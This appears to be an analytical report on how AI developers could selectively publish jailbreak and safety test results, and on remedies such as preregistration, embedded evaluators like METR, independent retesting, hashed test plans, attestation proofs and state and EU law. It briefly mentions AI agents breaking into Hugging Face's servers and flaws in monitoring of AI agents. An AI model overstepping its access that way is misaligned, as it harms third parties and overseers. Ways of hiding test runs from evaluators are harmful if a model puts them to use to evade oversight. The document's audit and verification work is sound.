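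STREAM's model answers also show how a reported interval can leave out a major source of uncertainty, the choice of questions. In one answer, an invented AI model scores 47.3% on average over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 8.2 points and a 95% interval of 42.1% to 52.5%. The margin of 5.2 points is twice 8.2/√10, so the interval reflects only variation between runs on the same questions. NIST would call this an interval for benchmark accuracy, but the answer doesn't label it as one.

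McCaslin and colleagues cite the finding that companies tested many private variants on Chatbot Arena, and warn that similar problems of selective reporting might arise in safety testing. Their main remedy is to require developers to report results under other test conditions, such as different safeguards, or state that they ran no such tests. This helps prevent developers from selecting a convenient setting, but not from selecting among repeated tests in the same setting.

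The guidance from Reuel and colleagues comes closest to covering hidden runs. It includes the question "Was the evaluation run on any previous model versions and not reported?" and others about how testers handled multiple comparisons and the risk of unreported evaluations. It also recommends public plans both before building a test and before running it. But the database has no field for the number of runs.

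They chose not to include pre-run commitments in the schema because their database extracts information from published documents, and they feared that fields with no published source would put developers off, as earlier reporting forms had done. Dhar and colleagues also want reports to be "easy to write" and don't want to require tests that need a lot of computing power.

These concerns are sensible because a standard has to be adopted to be useful, but a simple form can be complete and still give a safety reviewer very little information. The sample EvalCard for the open model OLMo-2-1124-7B-Instruct gives its safety result as 80.6 on a single benchmark and lists the metric as not available. A reader can't calculate an interval without knowing what the number measures and how many prompts it came from.

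None of the proposals in the table requires publishing every confirmatory result, publishing a count of all eligible runs, running an old test alongside its replacement, or running a fresh test of the released version. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science requires separate data for the final test, and STREAM requires the developer to identify the version, but neither requires both.

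Three of the five also weren't written for jailbreak tests. STREAM covers chemical and biological benchmarks and says its criteria aren't sufficient for adversarial testing. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science excludes tests of safeguards, and NIST's draft covers automated benchmarks. An automated benchmark usually has a fixed list of questions, which makes an independent attempt easy to define. Rules for jailbreak tests also have to cover human attackers who learn from each attempt.

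### Evidence that registration changes what researchers publish

Medicine has the longest experience with naming outcomes in advance. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. A significant benefit on the main outcome was found in 17 of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57%, Wilson interval 39% to 73%) and 2 of the 25 published later (8%, Wilson interval 2% to 25%), so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

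The public register ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, and researchers began to declare their main outcome there before they had results. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a measure related to heart disease other than the main outcome. Without registration, the researchers could have presented one of those measures as the main result. If all twelve had done so, at least 48% of the later trials would have looked successful, close to the 57% among earlier trials.

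This is suggestive, but a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of registration from other changes around 2000. Ordinary treatment for heart disease had improved, which makes it harder for a new drug to show an added benefit. Earlier researchers may also have found the treatments with the largest effects first. Kaplan and Irvin did check two other explanations, and found that the share of trials using a placebo hadn't changed and that industry funding wasn't related to success.

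Psychology offers a comparison that doesn't depend on time. Before researchers collect data for a Registered Report, a journal reviews the study's plan and agrees to publish the results, whatever they are. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 Registered Reports with 152 ordinary articles and found that the first hypothesis tested was supported in 44% of the reports and 96% of the articles.

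Part of that gap may come from the choice of topic. Many of the Registered Reports repeated earlier studies, and researchers may choose the format when they doubt that an effect exists. But a gap of 52 points is large. Registered Reports also resemble the proposed rules more closely than trial registers do, because they combine an advance plan with a commitment to publish.

Registration would be easier to evade in AI testing than in medicine, because jailbreak tests are easy to repeat. A developer can run one, see that the model passes, and file a plan the next day for a "confirmatory" test on the same prompts. A dated plan is therefore weak evidence unless someone can check that the prompts were new and that the log of runs is complete.

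## Checking that the rules were followed

A developer can promise to log every eligible run and still leave some out. Readers of the system card would not notice, because an unrecorded run leaves no gap in the log. Even one omission can matter, as the 4 in 200 example showed.

So either someone other than the developer has to check the log, or the developer has to run its tests in a way that records every run automatically. The table compares the main options. METR, in the first row, is a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models.

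| Check | What the checker sees | Who pays | Who controls publication | Selection that could escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators inside the company | Internal data, tools and staff | Donors, in METR's case | The evaluator, though the developer can redact | Runs missing from the records the evaluator examines |
| Government testing | The model, sometimes before release | Taxpayers | Depends on the agreement | Hidden runs |
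| Testing by a rival developer | The other company's model | The rival | The rival | Hidden runs |
| Dated fingerprint of a test plan | Nothing until the developer reveals the plan | The developer, at almost no cost | The developer | Unlisted plans, and tests run before the plan |
| Technical proof of a score | Evidence that a particular model got that score | The developer | The developer | Runs whose proofs stay private |

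### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. Сизов (2026) reports on the Ukrainian site InternetUA, in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues, and compares the arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks.

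In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope, so an evaluator whose scope is, for example, the monitoring of internal AI agents may have no right to ask for the log of jailbreak tests.

Some outside evaluators have already seen unpublished results and unreleased models. To review an Anthropic risk report from February 2026, METR received five passages left out of the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page describes a comparison of GPT-5.6 Sol with checkpoints, or saved versions, from before its release. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), which surveys AI companies on safety, that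 outside assessors of its o3 model received early checkpoints as well as the final candidates.

But an evaluator who sees some unpublished results may not have a right to see all of them. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has publicly promised an evaluator a complete list of its safety test runs. METR's *Updates* page lists eight reviews or tests of the two companies' systems in 2026, and none of the titles or summaries concerns a jailbreak rate.

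Inside access can reveal that a public claim is more definite than the private version. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private report was just below two. Anthropic considered a figure above two plausible, although it thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

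In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public report's wording matched Anthropic's central estimate but left out how uncertain the company was. An outsider with only that report couldn't have compared its wording with the company's actual view.

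METR also published how much its result depended on its choices of analysis. It estimated that scores on a capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4, below the confidence interval. These figures measure the pace of progress, but a developer could report a harm rate in the same way.

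### How an evaluator could check a log

A safety test uses computing time and sends prompts to a model, so it normally appears in job schedules and usage records, which are separate from the safety team's log. An evaluator with access to those records can check whether each safety test in them also appears in the log behind the system card.

Checking a random sample of runs will probably reveal that a developer left runs out of its log if it omitted many, but not if it omitted only one. Suppose the usage records show 1,000 eligible runs, and 20 of them are missing from the log. An evaluator who checks 150 at random has a 96% chance of finding at least one of the missing runs. If only one is missing, the chance is 15%. Since one hidden run can be enough to invalidate a claim, the evaluator should compare the full usage records with the full log, which software can do once both use the same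 run numbers.

The comparison would miss a run on a contractor's computers, or one that an engineer labelled as something else. It also wouldn't show whether the developer had chosen a convenient judge or attempt budget, though an evaluator who found results for two judges or two budgets in the records could ask why the developer published only one.

Evaluators also have limited time. The assessment of Anthropic's research speed took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff over eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews. Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* quotes a METR account describing independent organisations as badly under-resourced and struggling to respond to all of developers' safety claims. Money may be less of a constraint now, since METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. Hiring qualified people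 takes longer than raising money, which is another reason to have software do the routine comparison of logs.

### What evaluators may publish

An evaluator that finds hidden runs helps the public only if it can report them. Under the October terms that Сизов describes, Anthropic can't veto METR's publications, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. The number of times Anthropic ran a jailbreak test doesn't seem to fit any of those examples.

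METR's first large report after that announcement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), had broader redactions. METR says Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. The work had begun on 12 August, two months before Anthropic announced the narrower terms, which may explain the difference.

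METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. These disclosures help because, as in Dye's model, a company benefits from withholding evidence only while readers don't know whether the evidence exists. Once an evaluator says that it does, readers can be suspicious of the omission, even if they never learn the figure.

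In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies had sought significant control over publication because they feared losing trade secrets to rivals (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, 2026). One measure discussed was having company employees observe the evaluators at work.

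The fear is reasonable, because METR reported in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models, although it believed they had reached no sensitive information. But another of Reuters' sources pointed out that the information an evaluator needs to judge risk can include what a company regards as trade secrets. An employee may also say less to an evaluator when a company observer is in the room.

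OpenAI's November terms let its assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Even a short delay matters if it runs past a model's release, because customers and officials rely most on a system card in the first weeks. OpenAI previously had more discretion. In 2025 it told the Future of Life Institute that it reported outside testers' findings in system cards "where possible and relevant".

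### Whether the evaluators are independent

METR relies on donations and has a policy on conflicts of interest, but it accepts free access and model usage from the companies it assesses. Anthropic wrote in its October post that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic can also end METR's access at any time, whereas a bank can't dismiss its regulator.

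The objection about revocable access is stronger than the one about social ties. METR has published unwelcome judgements, including the one about the warning threshold, and in March 2026 it reported that one of its staff had found several new vulnerabilities in Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents. These cases are good evidence that METR doesn't simply approve what it reads. But outsiders can't see any criticism that an evaluator softened to keep its access, so its published reviews are a selected sample too.

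The companies also choose their evaluators. If a developer could try several and renew only the most favourable one's contract, it could select favourable results by choosing among evaluators, just as it could by choosing among test runs. Publishing every agreement, including those that end early, would make this harder.

### Employees who speak to evaluators

Evaluators depend on employees to tell them which records exist. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, and the two sides disagree about why. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI said the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out.

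Korbak said OpenAI's stated reason for the dismissal was the way Korbak had communicated with METR, and that OpenAI gave no further details. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate an incident in which its AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Korbak said talking to METR was part of the job. In a joint letter, the three said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. They feared that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

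It isn't clear from the public record which account is right. Either way, employees who aren't sure what they may tell an evaluator will probably say less. A written rule letting staff answer any question about which tests the company ran, and their results, would protect evaluators' access without exposing other secrets.

### Repeating the test from outside

An outside tester can run a new test instead of relying on the developer's records. Governments have done this with and without the developer's help. The UK AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's safeguards before release and found universal jailbreaks, and OpenAI published the finding. A government doesn't need permission to test a model that anyone can download. In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. With a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's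 most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested alongside it.

Rival developers can also test each other. In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, with some outer safeguards relaxed, and each published its results. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic said that designing such tests involves "an enormous number of degrees of freedom", too many for one team to explore. Each company faced a test whose prompts and judge it hadn't chosen, which makes it harder to use definitions that favor its own model. But a competitor has its own reasons to look for faults, and two companies that expect to test each other again might both be lenient.

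OpenAI describes the outside testing it commissions as open-ended, with teams applying their own methods. These teams can find weaknesses that the company missed, but they usually estimate a different rate from the one it published. To check a published figure, an outside team has to match all the developer's test conditions except the prompts, which should be new ones from the same source.

Suppose a developer published 4 successes in 200 attempts, and a government institute repeats the test under the same conditions and gets 100 successes in 2,000 new attempts. The institute's Wilson interval is 4.1% to 6.0%, so the published 2% was too low. The developer may have hidden runs with higher rates, or it may have been lucky. At a true rate of 5%, a single honest run gives 4 successes or fewer about one time in 38. The lowest of ten runs is that low 23% of the time, and the lowest of twenty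 41%. The retest makes selection more likely, but it doesn't show whether there were ten runs or twenty, or rule out a single lucky run.

A reviewer who only wants to know this model's jailbreak rate can use the institute's figure and ignore hidden runs. The number of hidden runs still matters for published figures that nobody has repeated.

Retesting many published figures can reveal that a developer tends to publish selectively, but not how many runs it made for any one figure. If a developer publishes whatever it finds, a retest under the same conditions should come out higher about as often as lower. If an institute retested 20 independent figures and found a higher harm rate for 17 or more of them, chance alone would produce such a result only about 0.1% of the time. Once the institute had checked that no difference between the tests had raised its own results, it would have good reason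 to ask for the log.

### Fingerprints of a test plan

The tools for proving that a plan existed before the results are old and cheap. The developer publishes a hash of the plan, the short code described earlier, as its fingerprint. The procedure has five steps:

1. The developer writes its test plan in a file and adds a long random number, which it keeps secret for now.
2. It runs the file through a standard hash function such as SHA-256, which produces a code of 64 characters.
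3. It posts the code with a date in a place where it can't alter either of them later.
4. It runs the test.
5. It publishes the plan and the random number with the results, and anyone can hash the file again and compare the codes.

Without the random number, a rival could hash thousands of likely plans until one matched, because test plans follow familiar templates. A developer who wanted to cheat by preparing two different plans with the same code would have to try about 2¹²⁸ files, and no publicly known method makes this feasible for SHA-256.

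A matching code proves that this exact plan existed on the date of posting and hasn't been edited since, but not that the test came afterwards. A developer could run the test on Monday, post the code on Tuesday and then present the result as planned in advance.

The procedure also can't show that there was only one plan. If each of the six definitions discussed earlier has two options, a developer could write 64 plans, post a code for each under a different name in a few minutes, and reveal only the plan that gave the lowest rate. The codes look random, so readers couldn't tell that they were related.

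The public register that the reporting rules call for fixes this if it lists each plan under the developer's name, with a deadline for revealing the plan. Including the previous entry's code in each new entry would protect the register against tampering, because changing or deleting an old entry would alter every code after it, and anyone who had saved a recent code would notice. Browser makers rely on similar public logs to catch fraudulent website certificates.

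A log of test runs can use the same chain, so that a developer can't delete a logged run without detection. But the chain can't be used to detect a run that the developer never entered. For the register to work, readers also have to refuse to treat unregistered results as confirmatory.

Public random numbers can keep a developer from using tests it ran before the plan to choose a favorable sample. NIST's randomness beacon publishes a new random number every minute. A plan could name a pool of 10,000 prompts and a model version, and state that the beacon's value at noon the following Monday will determine which 400 prompts are used in the test. Because the developer can't predict the selection, it can't choose the sample even if it has already tested all 10,000 prompts, and the interval keeps its coverage for the rate across the pool. The developer could still have trained the model on the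 pool, so someone else should hold the prompts until the draw.

### Proofs that a score is genuine

Some researchers want to replace trust in the developer's calculations with technical proof. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South and colleagues, 2024) uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let readers check the reported outputs without seeing the model's weights. The developer publishes a fingerprint of the weights, then runs the test and produces a proof that a model with that fingerprint gave those outputs. Producing the proof takes far more computing than running the model, which is a serious obstacle for the largest models.

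*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl and colleagues, 2025) uses secure hardware, which takes less computation. The test runs in a sealed part of a processor that neither the developer nor the auditor can look into. The hardware then signs a statement of which model, prompts and code produced the result. Readers have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the security of the design, but the developer can keep its model secret and the auditor its prompts.

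Both methods rule out an invented score or a swapped model, but they don't prevent selection, because a developer can produce ten valid proofs and publish only the best. A genuine signed score can also come from a bad judge, since the result depends on the judge included in the code.

Secure hardware could count test runs if an outside body encrypted the prompts so that only the sealed processor could read them, and the processor added one to a counter each time the test started. Every signed result would include its run number, so a developer that published result 7 would have to explain the first six runs, including any it had stopped early. The count would be complete for that set of prompts, though a developer could still tune its model on similar ones. Gray Swan's policy of publishing every result has much the same benefit and needs no special hardware.

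### What the law requires

All the checks so far depend on the developer's cooperation, on public money or on an outsider's access to the model. Companies have also made voluntary promises. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, for example, they pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. As of December 2026, three sets of legal rules come closest to requiring honest reports of safety tests.

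California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenues above $500 million. When they release a new model, these developers must publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators took part. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. These duties could therefore cover a jailbreak rate for biological weapons requests, but not a harm rate for gore.

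The Act doesn't mention confidence intervals, earlier versions or repeated tests, so a developer could comply by summarising the results of only its final test. The developer may redact trade secrets and information that would endanger public safety, but it has to describe the kind of material it removed, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

The Act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties for large developers of up to $1 million per violation. A developer that ran a weapons jailbreak test ten times and presented the lowest result as typical would be taking a legal risk. The Act exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. An engineer who reran a test after finding a real bug could probably rely on this exemption. The state would also need to learn of the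 other runs before it could bring a case.

Employees are the most likely source for that. California protects staff who assess these risks if they report a violation to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, or to people in the company with the power to investigate. Outside evaluators such as METR aren't among the listed recipients.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to California's law. Large developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and false statements count as violations. The 72-hour rule won't require developers to disclose unpublished jailbreak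 runs, because those aren't safety incidents.

The European Union's rules go further, but most of the reporting is private. Developers can voluntarily follow the EU's general-purpose AI code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. Under the code's safety and security chapter, developers of the most capable models give the EU's AI Office a report on each model, including its evaluation results. They must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and supply more if the AI Office asks.

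Random samples stop a developer from showing only its best responses within a test, but the developer can still leave out a whole test because it first decides which evaluations are relevant. The public may see only a summary of the report, and the code requires publishing one only where it is needed to assess or reduce the risks.

Officials have stronger powers under the AI Act, which lets the European Commission demand documents and information from a developer and fine it for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. The fine can be up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Commission has had the power to impose it since 2 August 2026. If the Commission asked for every run of a named jailbreak test on every candidate version, a developer that intentionally or negligently left one out would be committing an offence. Developers don't have to volunteer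 a list of these runs, so an official has to know enough to ask for it.
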